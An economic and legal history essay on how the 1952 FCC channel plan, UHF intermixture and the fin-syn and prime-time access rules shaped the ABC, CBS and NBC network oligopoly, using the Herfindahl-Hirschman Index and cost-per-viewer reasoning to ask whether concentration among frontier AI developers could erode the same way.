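# What Broke the Broadcast Network Oligopoly, and Whether Concentration in Frontier AI Could Erode the Same Way

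## Television networks, frontier AI developers and how concentration is measured

For about three decades, ABC, CBS and NBC dominated American broadcast television. Each ran a network, supplying the same programmes and advertising to many local stations at once. According to *Regulating Network Television*, a 1981 article by the economist Stanley Besen and the law professor Thomas Krattenmaker, the three drew almost 90 per cent of the audience in prime time, the evening hours with the most viewers and the most expensive advertising, in the 1979–80 season. Besen and Krattenmaker had just directed an inquiry into the networks for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations. Cable television, satellites, changes in federal rules and a fourth network, Fox, all later helped end the three companies' dominance.

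A small group of companies now leads the development of the most capable AI models. Like the television networks, they spend heavily before they serve any customers and little on each additional one, which favours a few large firms. The networks still lost their leading position. Whether the AI companies could lose theirs in a similar way depends on how closely the two businesses resemble each other and on what counts as losing a leading position.

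### How a network worked around 1970

A television network bought or made programmes, paid local stations to carry them, and sold advertisers access to the combined national audience. Most of these stations were affiliates, which were separately owned and carried a network's programmes under contract. Each affiliate held its own federal licence and could refuse a programme. Independent stations were neither owned by a network nor under contract with one.

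Networks made their own news and bought most of their drama and comedy from outside producers. In the early 1950s, advertisers often produced or commissioned shows and delivered them to the networks. The networks then took over developing and choosing programmes. *Networks*, an encyclopedia entry from the Museum of Broadcast Communications, traces this shift through the decade. By 1968 the networks produced or directly controlled 96.7 per cent of their evening programme hours, up from 67.2 per cent in 1957. These figures come mainly from studies the networks commissioned and appear in *Mt. Mansfield Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1971), a ruling on the FCC's programme rules by the Second Circuit federal appeals court. A network could control a series that an outside studio filmed, holding the right to show it and having a large say over scripts and casting.

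A network's contract with an affiliate divided advertising time and cash between them. Besen, Krattenmaker and colleagues (1984), in *Misregulating Television*, set out the terms using industry data they gathered for the FCC inquiry, mostly for the years around 1980. In a programme of half an hour or less, the network usually sold all the advertising inside the show and the station sold the spots between shows. The network also paid the station a fee under a standard formula. NBC, for example, counted an hour of prime time as one full hour and an hour of daytime as 35 per cent of one. It paid nothing for the first 24 of these weighted hours each month and typically a third of the station's agreed hourly rate for each one after that. A station with a rate of $3,000 that carried 100 weighted hours in a month would receive $76,000.

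The fees networks paid affiliates made up only about 7 per cent of an affiliate's revenue but were large relative to profit. If the networks had paid nothing in 1980 and everything else had stayed the same, affiliates' profits would have fallen by about a third and the networks' profits would have almost doubled.

An affiliate that turned down a network programme usually replaced it with a syndicated one, which a distributor sold directly to stations, market by market. According to *The Economics of Prime Time Access* (1973), stations liked to sell up to five minutes of advertising in an inexpensive syndicated show, plus the spots around it, whereas a network usually kept three minutes of a half-hour for itself. But the station had to pay for the syndicated show. In Besen and colleagues' analysis, the station's choice depends on the fee the network pays it. Suppose a station would make 90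 from a syndicated show after paying for it, and 40 from the spots around a network programme. It will then carry the network programme for any fee above 50. If the station's audience adds 55 to the network's advertising revenue, the two can agree on a fee between 50 and 55. If the syndicated show would make the station 100, the station needs a fee of 60, which is more than its audience adds to the network's revenue, so the network does better to let it show the syndicated programme.

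Networks mostly won this contest. Affiliates carried about 95 per cent of the prime-time programming they were offered, and Besen and colleagues could not find a single commercial station that, over 25 years, had refused an affiliation offer from one of the three networks to stay independent or join a fourth.

The split of the gain between networks and affiliates depended on how many good stations a city had. Stations on VHF, the older band of television frequencies, gave a better picture than stations on UHF, which the FCC opened later. An affiliate in a city with three VHF stations received higher fees than a similar affiliate in a city with four, where a network could more easily switch to another station. The scarcity of channels, which resulted from a plan the FCC adopted in 1952, therefore helped affiliates as well as networks, but it hurt anyone who wanted to start a fourth network.

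Each network also owned five VHF stations, the most that federal rules allowed. All three owned stations in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and the stations they owned brought in almost a third of network profits, according to *Financial Organization and Programming Practices* (1978), a chapter of a broadcasting textbook. The networks did not have to negotiate fees with stations they owned. Outside prime time, network-owned stations carried 96 per cent of the network's programmes, while affiliates carried only 79 per cent.

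### Why networks form at all

A television signal from a mast on the ground travels a limited distance, and no single transmitter in the United States could reach as much as a tenth of the population. Broadcasting therefore has to be local. Programmes pull the other way, because one more viewer adds nothing to the cost of making a show. The cost per viewer is

average cost = F ÷ n + c

where F is the fixed cost of making the programme, n is the number of viewers and c is the cost of serving one more of them. For a broadcast programme c is close to zero. A show that costs $500,000 to make costs 50 cents a viewer if one million people watch and one cent a viewer if fifty million do. A network gets from the first figure to the second by sending the same show to stations all over the country. It can also afford a more lavish show than any one station could, which draws more viewers and lowers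 the cost per viewer again.

This explains why stations share programmes. Besen and colleagues give three reasons why one company would supply a whole evening of them. An advertiser can buy time across the country in a single deal and know that the commercial will run at the same hour in each market. A station can sign one contract for hundreds of programmes. And a company with a full schedule can use a few hits to pay for its failures. A distributor of single shows had none of these advantages and had to negotiate with every station for every programme.

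These economies have limits, since viewers want local news and a baseball team matters most in its own city. More importantly, economies of scale explain why networks are large, but not why there were only three. Besen and colleagues make this distinction and cite economic studies which found that at least one more full-scale network, and perhaps three more, could have been profitable if all networks had had equally good stations. They blame the FCC's own policies for the lack of competitors. The FCC had spent decades pursuing a different theory, that the networks' contracts with stations and producers shut rivals out. Besen and Krattenmaker were advocating the repeal of most of the contract rules, but the figures on how few stations a fourth network could reach strongly support their explanation.

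### What a frontier AI developer does

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The developer then sells subscriptions to the model, or charges other companies by the amount of text processed when their software uses it through an interface. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

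The formula for a television programme also applies to AI models. If a model costs $1 billion to train, an illustrative figure, training costs a dollar per query over a billion queries and one cent per query over a hundred billion. But c, the cost of serving each additional user, is different. An extra viewer costs a broadcaster nothing, while every AI query uses chips and electricity, and a long task by an AI agent uses a great deal of both. An AI developer therefore needs compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that run AI models, both to train a model and to serve it, and needs more as use grows.

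A network could reach a household only through a station with one of a scarce number of licensed channels, whereas AI developers reach users over the internet, where no regulator limits how many can operate. If something keeps frontier developers few, it is probably the money, chips, data or skilled people that training requires. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper on the industry's supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) finds that the use of frontier models is spread over about a dozen providers, while single companies dominate some steps in chipmaking.

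Frontier AI developers face two kinds of competitor that had no close equivalent in network television. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with sufficient hardware can download, run and alter. The best of these now come from Chinese companies and trail the leading models by some months. Fast followers match the leaders' earlier capabilities some months later at much lower cost, whether or not they publish the parameters. The nearest equivalent in television was an independent station showing reruns of last year's network hits, but the station needed to buy the rights from the programme's owner, whereas a fast follower can build its own model without permission.

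### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's market share as a percentage, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has one share of 100, so its HHI is 10,000. Three equal firms have 33.3 per cent each, and 3 × 33.3² gives about 3,333. Ten equal firms give 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. If three networks had 30 per cent of the audience each and ten small stations had 1 per cent each, the networks would contribute 2,700 points and the ten stations together would contribute 10.

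Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. An HHI of 2,500 is equivalent to four equal firms, and the 2,710 in the previous example to about 3.7. American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

A high HHI does not prove that firms have market power, the ability to hold prices or terms at a level that competition would not allow. Akimitsu repeats the standard warnings that a firm may have a large share because it is better at its job, and that the HHI depends on how the market is defined. One study he cites found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

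The boundary problem is acute in television. Viewers choose among the channels in their own town, so national shares can be misleading. Besen and colleagues complained that the FCC had never settled whether a local video market included only the channels a household received, also those it could receive if it paid for cable, or rented videocassettes as well. The FCC also hadn't settled whether to count viewers or dollars. AI raises the same difficulty because a developer's share of queries, its share of revenue and its lead in capability are different things. A company could have the best model and only a modest share of everyday use.

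### Three meanings of erosion

People who say that the networks' dominance eroded may mean any of three things, and the HHI captures only part of them.

The simplest form of erosion is a loss of audience or, for an AI company, of customers. It should be measured by market share, because a company's sales can grow while its share falls. A developer whose sales double in a year when the market triples has lost a third of its share, and may not notice.

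A firm can also lose profit and bargaining power, though not necessarily at the same rate as it loses audience. Broadcast networks have lost much of their audience but gained bargaining power over their affiliates. Networks used to pay their affiliates. By 2025, affiliates were paying networks a flat rate or a percentage of the fees they collect from cable and satellite companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Broadcast TV Networks and Affiliates* (2026). Networks need stations less now that they can stream programmes directly to viewers, and they still supplied 25 of the 30 most-watched programmes of the 2025–26 season.

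Besen and Krattenmaker would not count such a change as a gain or a loss for the public. They saw networks, stations and producers as partners in a joint venture, quarrelling over a shared profit, and thought only the entry of more networks would do much for viewers. Likewise, if chipmakers raise their prices, AI developers earn less, but no new developer appears and customers have no more choice. The power that matters is therefore power over customers and would-be rivals.

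Finally, erosion may mean that one set of dominant firms has given way to another. Disney agreed to buy ABC's parent company in 1995, and Viacom, the owner of Paramount, merged with CBS in 1999. The FCC's *Empowering Local Broadcast TV Stations to Meet Their Public Interest Obligations* (2025), a staff notice asking for public comment, described a broadcast market dominated by four large networks whose owners also hold cable and streaming services. The HHI can miss such a change because it stays the same if three new firms take over the exact shares of three old ones. It also depends on whether one counts channels or owners. Ten channels with a tenth of the audience each give an HHI of 1,000, but if three companies own four, three and three of them, the HHI by owner is 3,400, slightly higher than for three equal networks.

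In the strict sense, erosion is a lasting loss of both share and market power by the leading firms, with no new handful of firms replacing them. For television, the question is whether ABC, CBS and NBC suffered that or something less, and which forces were responsible. For AI, the question is whether any of those forces could act on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or whether a few new firms are more likely to replace them.

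## How the 1952 channel plan limited television to three networks

The three networks owed much of their position to a shortage of stations, which resulted from decisions the FCC made between 1945 and 1952. The FCC intended the first of these decisions to be temporary.

### The freeze and the 108 stations

Besen and Krattenmaker recount that in 1945 the FCC expected television to end up in the UHF band but opened some VHF channels at once so that commercial broadcasting could begin. The FCC drew up a table of the channels each city could use. The economist Douglas Webbink, in *The Impact of UHF Promotion*, counts 405 assignments in that table, all VHF, across the 140 largest markets. New York, Chicago and Los Angeles had seven each.

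Two stations on the same channel interfere with each other if they are too close together, and by 1948 the FCC had evidence that its channel table allowed too little distance between them. On 30 September 1948 it stopped granting permits for new stations while it studied the problem. It expected this freeze to last about six months, but hearings on interference and colour television extended it to three and a half years. Companies that already held permits could still build, and 108 stations were on the air when the freeze ended. All of them used VHF, and many people in the large cities they served already owned sets that could receive only VHF.

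The FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* (April 1952) lifted the freeze and set out a new national table of channel assignments. The table kept the 12 VHF channels then in use (2 to 13) and added 70 UHF channels (14 to 83), which made up 1,433 of its 2,002 assignments. Anyone who wanted a channel not listed for their town usually had to persuade the FCC to change the table first. The FCC argued that a single national plan would fit in more stations than deciding applications separately. It also feared that if it gave out channels on demand, the towns slowest to apply would find none left.

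All 108 existing stations stayed in the VHF band. Moving all television to UHF, as the FCC had once intended, would have put old and new stations on the same footing, but by 1952 it would also have disrupted every existing station and forced viewers to buy converters. Robert Jones, a commissioner who voted against the plan, later speculated that the FCC had chosen its limits on power, antenna height and distance to suit the existing stations, and called the result a "tremendous windfall" for their owners. His letter appears in *The Darkened Channels*, a 1962 *Harvard Law Review* note on the UHF problem. Besen and Krattenmaker also think the 108 licences limited the FCC's choices.

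### Small service areas and mixed bands

When a small town has a television station, larger cities nearby can't use the same channel. Suppose six channels are usable in a region with three towns, all too close together to share a channel. The FCC can give each town two low-powered stations, so that every household receives two. Or it can assign all six channels to powerful transmitters that cover the whole region, so that every household receives six. The first arrangement gives each town its own stations but has room for only two networks, while the second has room for six.

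The FCC leaned towards spreading stations across the country. It listed its priorities in order: one television service for every part of the country, one station for every community, a choice of two services everywhere, and two stations for every community. It would then assign the remaining channels according to population, location and the service a place already received. It did not follow the list mechanically, and it gave big cities more channels than small ones. But it also gave every state some VHF channels, even when a channel could have gone to a large city across the state line. *The Darkened Channels* reports that only 33 of the 100 largest markets received more than two VHF channels. In the other 67, a third network could not have its own VHF station.

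The FCC's second decision was to put VHF and UHF stations in the same cities, a practice known as intermixture, rather than make some cities all VHF and others all UHF. Its main argument was that VHF signals travel further, so spreading them over as many cities as possible would bring television to more rural homes. It expected manufacturers to respond by building sets that received both bands. The first VHF stations had also started with few sets to reach, and the FCC thought UHF would outgrow its difficulties in the same way.

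CBS, DuMont (the weakest of the four networks then operating) and many set manufacturers had warned against widespread mixing of VHF and UHF stations in the same cities. A household that already received a VHF station would have to buy an adapter, and often a new aerial, to see a UHF one. Advertisers and networks would prefer the stations with larger audiences. FM radio had recently struggled because existing sets could not receive it, even though it sounded better than AM. The FCC replied that AM had been a mature business when FM arrived, whereas television was still young.

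The objectors were right. Few homes could receive UHF, so UHF stations had small audiences, earned little from advertising and could not attract popular network programmes. Without those programmes, viewers had little reason to buy UHF sets. Webbink's figures show that the number of commercial UHF stations on the air fell from 121 at the start of 1954 to 75 at the start of 1960, while the number of commercial VHF stations rose from 233 to 440. More than half of the UHF stations that opened between 1952 and 1960 had closed by the end of the period, compared with 2.3 per cent of VHF stations.

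Besen and colleagues name a third limit, the amount of spectrum the FCC allocated to television. DuMont had complained about this too. The FCC answered that adding VHF channels would mean taking frequencies from other radio services, and that nobody had made a specific proposal to do so.

### DuMont's rival plan

Allen B. DuMont Laboratories was the only party to submit its own national plan. The first version kept VHF and UHF apart everywhere except in one metropolitan area, and the FCC rejected it on technical grounds. The second version, from 1951, accepted some mixing but gave as many major markets as possible at least four VHF channels. DuMont reasoned that a network needed VHF stations in most of the largest cities to survive. In large cities with only one or two VHF channels, DuMont expected to be left with UHF stations that would take years to build an audience.

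The FCC and DuMont plans assigned at least one channel to nearly all the same communities, and most communities would have received the same number of VHF and UHF channels under either. The main dispute was over the big cities. The FCC refused to make four VHF stations in each major market its top priority, because it thought states and small communities had a claim to channels of their own. It also objected that DuMont had reserved no channels for educational stations. As for a fourth network, the FCC predicted only that "healthy economic competition" would exist under its own table.

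DuMont left the network business on 15 September 1955. *The Darkened Channels* calls it a casualty of the plan. The shortage of VHF stations did hurt DuMont, but ABC faced the same shortage and survived. Baughman, in *ABC and the Destruction of American Television, 1953-1961*, describes networking in 1953 as effectively a duopoly of CBS and NBC. ABC had 13 affiliates, could reach only a third of the country, and was short of money. In February 1953 the FCC let a cinema chain, United Paramount Theatres, acquire ABC, reasoning that three networks would serve the public better than two.

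The stronger networks could also use the shortage against station owners. Baughman says NBC made Westinghouse trade its Philadelphia station for NBC's station in Cleveland. If Westinghouse had refused, it would have lost its NBC affiliation and had to join ABC. With so few good stations available, at least one of the two weak networks was likely to fail. The takeover of ABC helps explain why DuMont failed and ABC survived.

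### What partial coverage costs

A network that reaches fewer homes spreads the cost of each programme over fewer homes. Suppose, for example, that 50 million homes have television and a network spends $500,000 on a programme.

| | Established network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Programme bill | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Share of homes within reach | 100 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Homes within reach | 50 million | 30 million |
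| Cost per home reached | 1 cent | 1.67 cents |

The new network pays 1.67 times as much per home as its rivals because it reaches only 60% as many homes with the same programme bill. Advertisers pay for viewers, so they will not pay it more per home to cover the difference. It could bring the cost back to one cent per home by cutting its programme bill to $300,000, but it would then spend less on shows than its rivals and lose viewers in the homes it did reach.

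Besen and colleagues calculate that each of the three networks reached between 96 and 98 per cent of television homes in 1979. A fourth network using the remaining stations on the air in 1980 could have reached at most 63.6 per cent, so it would have paid about one and a half times as much per home reached. In 26 per cent of all homes, it would also have been the only one of the four on UHF. Filling every vacant channel in the FCC's table would have raised its reach to 91.3 per cent, but 41 per cent of homes would have received it on UHF and its three rivals on VHF.

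### Attempts at repair

UHF broadcasters asked the FCC to undo the mixing of VHF and UHF channels, city by city. The FCC refused at first. In 1956 it announced that the best long-term solution was to move all television to UHF, and that in the meantime it would make selected cities all-UHF. It set no date for the full move, which never happened.

The selective policy achieved little more. By 1962 the FCC had decided to convert six cities, among them Peoria, Fresno and Evansville, Indiana, and had turned down petitions for twelve others. Three of the six had not yet switched. In Evansville a VHF station went on the air in September 1956, and five months later the FCC decided to make the city all-UHF. The station had a right to a hearing before it lost its channel, and the hearing lasted until July 1961. In the area around Albany, New York, where 80 per cent of television homes could already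 receive UHF, the FCC chose an all-UHF plan, but within six months it reversed itself and gave the area three VHF stations.

Other proposals would have added VHF stations, mostly to help ABC. In 1955 CBS offered two plans that would have given most major markets a third VHF channel. *The Darkened Channels* suggests that CBS may have been willing to accommodate ABC if this kept out a fourth network. The FCC also hoped to obtain more VHF spectrum from other users, but by 1961 national defence needs had ruled this out. The FCC then agreed to consider adding VHF stations, spaced closer than normal, in only ten markets. None of these measures would have given a fourth network comparable stations across the country.

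Congress tried a different approach with the All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962, under which the FCC required all new television sets shipped after 30 April 1964 to receive UHF as well as VHF. VHF station owners preferred this to the risk of losing their channels, and many members of Congress wanted the FCC to stop converting individual cities. The FCC promised that if the bill passed, it would suspend its plans to convert eight more cities, which would have freed UHF stations there from VHF competition.

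The share of homes with a UHF set rose from 7.3 per cent in 1963 to 54.9 per cent in 1969, and the number of commercial UHF stations doubled from 88 in 1964 to 182 in 1970. Webbink doubts that the act caused all of this growth. By 1970 broadcasters were using 508 of the 551 commercial VHF assignments, so a company that wanted to open a station usually had to choose UHF anyway. The share of UHF stations reporting a profit fell from about 57 per cent in 1962 to 45 per cent in 1968, although the later figure includes many young stations. Webbink estimates that the extra tuners cost buyers at least $550 million between 1964 and 1968, or about $6 million for each UHF station added, when a small black-and-white station cost around $300,000 to build.

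The act solved only part of the problem for a would-be network. UHF stations still had higher transmission costs and a weaker signal over rough ground, and the three networks still supplied the most popular programmes to competing VHF stations. UHF stations needed a network's programmes to attract viewers, but a new network could not afford such programmes until it had healthy stations in almost every large city. The United Network, also known as Overmyer, tried to start in 1967 but soon closed. Cable later did more to reduce UHF's disadvantage, since it delivered UHF and VHF stations over the same wire.

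Engineers also questioned whether VHF had to be so scarce. A 1973 report from the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy, *Technical Analysis of VHF Television Broadcasting Frequency Assignment Criteria*, recommended that the FCC revise its station spacing rules to reflect better equipment and twenty years of experience. This would have allowed more VHF stations, but they might not have been enough for a new network. In *New Television Networks* (1975), the economist Rolla Edward Park modelled networks built on various combinations of stations, including such extra ones, and found that most networks with incomplete coverage would lose money.

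### What the Network Inquiry staff found

The staff of the FCC's Network Inquiry delivered their final report in October 1980. According to Besen and Krattenmaker, who directed the inquiry, the staff concluded that the 1952 plan had ensured there would be no more than three over-the-air networks for a very long time. The plan assigned many stations to communities too small to support more than one or two, and in many larger markets a fourth network would have had to compete on UHF against three VHF rivals.

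This conclusion holds only if advertisers would have supported a fourth network with equal coverage. Otherwise, the channel plan made no difference. Park's 1975 model suggested that a fourth network with full national coverage could have operated profitably alongside the other three, but only after a severe restructuring of the regulations. Park (1980) updated this work for the research organisation RAND in *New Television Networks* and found that such a network would "almost certainly be viable", mainly because advertising revenue per household had grown so much.

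The evidence that a shortage of channels, rather than of advertising revenue, limited the number of networks is strong for the 1970s but weaker for the early 1950s, when the advertising market was much smaller. ABC and DuMont both struggled in that earlier period, but they lacked stations as well as revenue, so their difficulties do not show which shortage was the limit.

Besen and colleagues say the FCC probably did not fully understand the effect of its decisions when it made them. The agency may have misjudged how well UHF would do, but DuMont had warned it in 1951 of the danger to network competition, and the FCC summarised DuMont's argument in the order before rejecting it.

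The FCC could have made room for a fourth network by assigning channels differently, without breaking up the other three, because the government controlled the scarce input, channels. Governments have only partial control of this kind over AI, through inputs such as chips and electricity.

### Whether smaller towns got their own stations

The FCC made this choice because the Communications Act of 1934 required it to distribute radio service fairly among the states and communities, and because local stations could cover local news, politics and sport in a way that a distant transmitter would not. DuMont thought small towns near a big city should rely on that city's stations, but the FCC hoped that enterprising people in those towns would find ways to pay for their own stations.

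The plan spread television widely. The number of commercial VHF stations rose from 108 in 1952 to 508 in 1970, and almost every home could eventually receive the three networks. Many towns still had no station of their own. The FCC had assigned channels to more than 1,260 communities, but by January 1970 only 872 stations were on the air, including educational ones, and the largest cities had several each.

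The stations that did open carried little local material. Webbink cites a survey of 56 commercial stations that averaged about 16 hours of local programming a week. That average barely changed between 1962 and 1967. Affiliates carried less local programming than independents. Most viewers in smaller places therefore had a nearby station that mainly showed the same network programmes as stations elsewhere.

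DuMont's plan might have hurt small towns less than the FCC implied. Like the FCC's plan, it assigned a channel to nearly every community on the FCC's list. Some would have had UHF instead of VHF, but UHF stations could do well where they faced little VHF competition. The main losers would probably have been rural households out of range of UHF signals, which didn't reach as far as VHF, and the FCC's first priority was service to every part of the country.

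## What the rules on programme ownership and evening schedules did

The FCC left the 1952 channel plan in place and tried to limit the networks' power by other means. In 1970 it restricted the rights networks could own in programmes and how much of the evening they could fill. Later in the decade the Justice Department added more limits. These rules covered contracts, schedules and ownership, and none created a new channel.

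### What the rules forbade

The Financial Interest and Syndication Rules, or fin-syn rules, barred a network from syndicating any programme within the United States, even one it had made itself. It could sell its own programme to an independent syndicator but could not keep a share of the syndicator's revenue. When a network bought a programme from an outside producer, it could buy only the right to show it on the network, not the rerun rights, a share of the rerun profits or the right to sell it abroad. Besen and colleagues report that the rules applied to any company supplying at least 15 hours of programmes a week to at least 25 affiliates in ten or more states. The FCC chose this definition so that only ABC, CBS and NBC would meet it.

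A network paid a licence fee for two showings of each episode. The fee usually did not cover the cost of production, and the producer hoped to make up the difference from reruns. Independent stations liked to show a rerun series five days a week, so a series that made 25 episodes a year had to last four years on a network to fill 20 weeks, and few did.

The Prime Time Access Rule, also adopted in 1970, limited affiliates in the 50 largest markets to three hours of network entertainment between 7 and 11 p.m. Eastern time, including reruns of old network shows. Only about a third of viewers lived outside those markets, too few to justify a separate network service, so the networks gave up the time everywhere. The FCC told all three in a letter to give up the same period, so they kept 8 to 11 p.m. and left the earlier part of the evening to the stations. In 1975 the FCC let them take back an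 hour on Sundays for news and family programmes.

The Justice Department sued the three networks in 1972, charging each with monopolising prime-time entertainment. Between 1976 and 1980 the networks settled before trial by accepting consent decrees, court orders to which both sides agree. The decrees repeated the ban on buying syndication rights. For ten years they also limited each network to making 2.5 hours a week of its own prime-time entertainment, roughly a ninth of its evening schedule.

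The decrees also restricted three terms that were common in contracts with producers:

- Options let a network renew a series each year, usually for four to seven years, at prices set at the start.
- Exclusivity clauses kept episodes off other stations while the network kept renewing the series.
- Spin-off clauses gave the network first call on a new series built around a character from the old one.

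Besen and colleagues found that the limits on these terms did little more than write existing practice into law. The limit on in-house production also had little effect, at least by the mid-1980s. In 1984–85 the networks produced less than 1 per cent of prime-time entertainment series in-house, according to figures from the independent stations' trade association cited in the FCC's order repealing fin-syn (Federal Register, 1995). The fin-syn rules had already removed much of the incentive to make programmes, because a network could not share in the revenue from reruns.

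### The leverage theory

The FCC feared that the networks would use their control of distribution to take over production. This is a version of the leverage theory, which holds that a firm with power in one market can use it to gain a monopoly in another. Judge Richard Posner set out the FCC's argument and his objections to it in *Schurz Communications, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (1992), in which the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit struck down a revised version of the fin-syn rules.

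A producer needed one of the three networks to reach a national audience, so a network could refuse to buy a series unless the producer also gave up the rerun rights. With those rights, the networks could refuse to sell reruns to independent stations, which competed with the networks' affiliates and depended on reruns for much of their income.

The FCC also hoped that producers would earn more if they kept their rerun rights. They could then invest the money in new shows to sell directly to stations, and become "a stable and continuing alternate source of programs".

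The fear that networks would demand rerun rights had some basis. In the decade before 1970 they acquired the syndication rights to as many as 35 per cent of their prime-time series, and a share of the syndicator's profits in considerably more. Posner later wrote in the Seventh Circuit's follow-up case, *Capital Cities/ABC, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), that networks had rarely bought such rights before the rules, but the earlier ruling's 35 per cent figure contradicts this and is more specific.

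There was much less reason to think that the networks would withhold reruns from independent stations. A network that refused to sell a rerun would give up guaranteed revenue in the hope of weakening a competitor, and the other two networks would share any benefit without giving up any revenue. Besen and colleagues knew of no evidence on whether this strategy would be profitable. They also pointed out that a network could hurt independents more with an exclusivity clause, which could keep a hit such as *M\*A\*S\*H* out of syndication for as long as the network kept making new episodes.

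### Why a rule on contract terms leaves bargaining power alone

The networks had bargaining power because there were only three of them. Besen and Krattenmaker argue that a rule against one contract term cannot change this. If a network may no longer take a share of rerun profits, it can pay less for the first run, which leaves both it and the producer about as well off as before.

Posner illustrates the argument with a hypothetical programme whose first run would sell for $2 million in a competitive market and whose reruns would sell for $1 million. A network with bargaining power pays half of each price. The FCC then forbids the network to buy the reruns.

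| | First run | Reruns | Producer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive market | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Powerful network buys both | $1 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Powerful network may buy only the first run | $1 million | At most $500,000, from another buyer | At most $1.5 million |

Posner reasons that no other buyer will pay more than $500,000 for the reruns, because the producer would already have sold them to a buyer willing to pay more. The rule therefore leaves the producer no better off and may leave it worse off.

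The rule might not have helped producers even if networks had forced them to sell their rerun rights. Suppose a syndicator would have paid $1 million for a programme's reruns, but the network insisted on buying the first-run and rerun rights together and offered $1.5 million for the pair. Under the rule, the producer can sell the reruns to the syndicator for $1 million. But the network has already learned that the producer will make the programme for $1.5 million in total, so it can cut its offer for the first run to $500,000, which leaves the producer no better off.

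This reply assumes that the network can cut the licence fee as far as it likes. But someone has to pay for filming before any reruns exist, and licence fees already fell short of production costs. If the producer could not borrow enough to make the programme at a lower fee, the network would have to pay more, and the rule could have helped the producer keep some of the gain from reruns.

There is little evidence on licence fees, which would show how often this happened. During the repeal proceedings a coalition of producers complained that the networks had lowered fees since regaining the right to buy a share in programmes, but it gave no documentation. CBS cited industry analysts who found average fees per hour almost unchanged between 1992–93 and 1994–95. Neither claim covers the 1970s, when the rules should have pushed fees down if Posner was right.

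Besen and colleagues make the same argument about the consent decrees. The leading film studios complained that long options let a network keep a hit at a price set before anyone knew it would succeed, but producers of hits usually renegotiated their fees. The Justice Department charged that the contract terms let each network monopolise its own programming, though the other networks could have bid for the same series at the start. Besen and colleagues accept that a network might buy extra option years simply to keep programmes from a new competitor. They think this is unlikely to work, because the options covered particular series and a new network could order others from the same studios.

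They saw this, like the networks' disputes with affiliates, as a quarrel over a shared profit. Several of the producers were parts of large companies such as Gulf and Western, which owned Paramount. Moving money from ABC to Paramount did not give viewers another channel. The FCC hoped it would lead producers to make more shows for direct sale to stations, but if such shows lost money, a producer would have no reason to make them even if its profits elsewhere rose.

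Producers gained more potential buyers because cable channels and videocassettes gave them other places to sell, not because of the rules. By 1992 each of the three networks bought only about 7 per cent of the video and film programming sold each year, roughly a third of its share in 1970.

### Who bears the risk of a flop

Posner thought the rules did more than fail. He argued that they harmed small producers by taking away a way to share risk.

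Suppose one series in ten reaches syndication, and its reruns then earn $10 million. The rerun rights to a new series are worth $1 million on average, but a producer with only one series has a nine-in-ten chance of earning nothing from them. A network that buys the rights to 30 series can expect about three successes, worth $30 million. It could pay $800,000 for each set of rights, $24 million in all, and still expect a profit. Many small producers would prefer a certain $800,000 to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million, but the fin-syn rules prohibited this deal.

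Large studios could bear the risk themselves because they made many series. Posner used this to explain why established producers supported a rule that limited their own right to sell but limited their smaller competitors more. Before 1970, networks had been more likely to buy syndication rights from small producers than from large ones, as we would expect if he was right.

The argument has a gap, because a small producer could still sell its rerun rights to anyone except a network, including a studio or large syndicator that could also pool the risk of many series. The rules may therefore have made small producers dependent on studios instead of networks, without necessarily putting them out of business. Posner admitted that his analysis "may for all we know be all wet".

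### What changed while the rules were in force

The networks had 90 per cent of prime-time viewers in 1970 and still had almost 90 per cent in 1979–80. By 1992 their share had fallen to 62 per cent, which the Seventh Circuit attributed mainly to cable and videocassettes. The FCC wanted the rules to increase the number of companies supplying programmes, not to reduce the networks' audience directly, so the number of suppliers is a fairer test of the rules.

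The results were poor by that test. In 1992 there were 40 per cent fewer producers of prime-time programmes than two decades earlier. The eight largest, mostly Hollywood studios, had raised their share from 50 to 70 per cent. Posner thought this supported his argument about risk.

The rules may not have caused all of this decline. The access rule left the networks fewer evening hours to fill, so they needed fewer series. The number of suppliers also kept falling after the FCC relaxed the fin-syn rules in 1993. In 1990–91, 31 companies had contracts to supply prime-time series to ABC, CBS or NBC. There were 26 in 1991–92 and 29 in 1993–94, but only 17 in the schedules for autumn 1995. If the fin-syn rules had been the main cause of concentration, the decline should have slowed or reversed after 1993. The FCC blamed the riskiness of prime-time programmes and the large studios' growing share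 of the business.

Production was still far less concentrated than networking. If the eight largest producers had been equal in size, each would have had 8.75 per cent of the market, and together they would have added about 610 points to the HHI. A market of three equal networks has an HHI of 3,333. The networks' bargaining power came from concentration among the networks themselves, which the rules did not change.

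The number of independent stations grew fivefold between 1970 and 1992. Producers and station owners could credit the rules, which protected the independents' supply of reruns. But most independents were on UHF, and, as the Seventh Circuit noted in 1994, cable had removed much of the disadvantage of UHF stations. Programme owners also had good reason to sell reruns to independents even without the rules. The access rule probably helped independents more, because it kept their strongest competitors from showing new or old network programmes in the early evening.

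### What the access rule created

The access rule created a market for new syndicated shows by barring affiliates in the large cities from carrying the networks' entertainment for part of the evening. The number of these shows and of companies making them rose after 1970. Besen and colleagues, who wanted the access rule repealed, credit it rather than fin-syn for the increase.

Most of the shows were cheap to make, because a syndicated show reached fewer stations than a network programme and earned less. Stations filled the time with evening versions of daytime game shows such as *The Newlywed Game*, with programmes the networks had dropped, such as *The Lawrence Welk Show* and *Hee Haw*, and with talk and magazine shows such as *Entertainment Tonight*.

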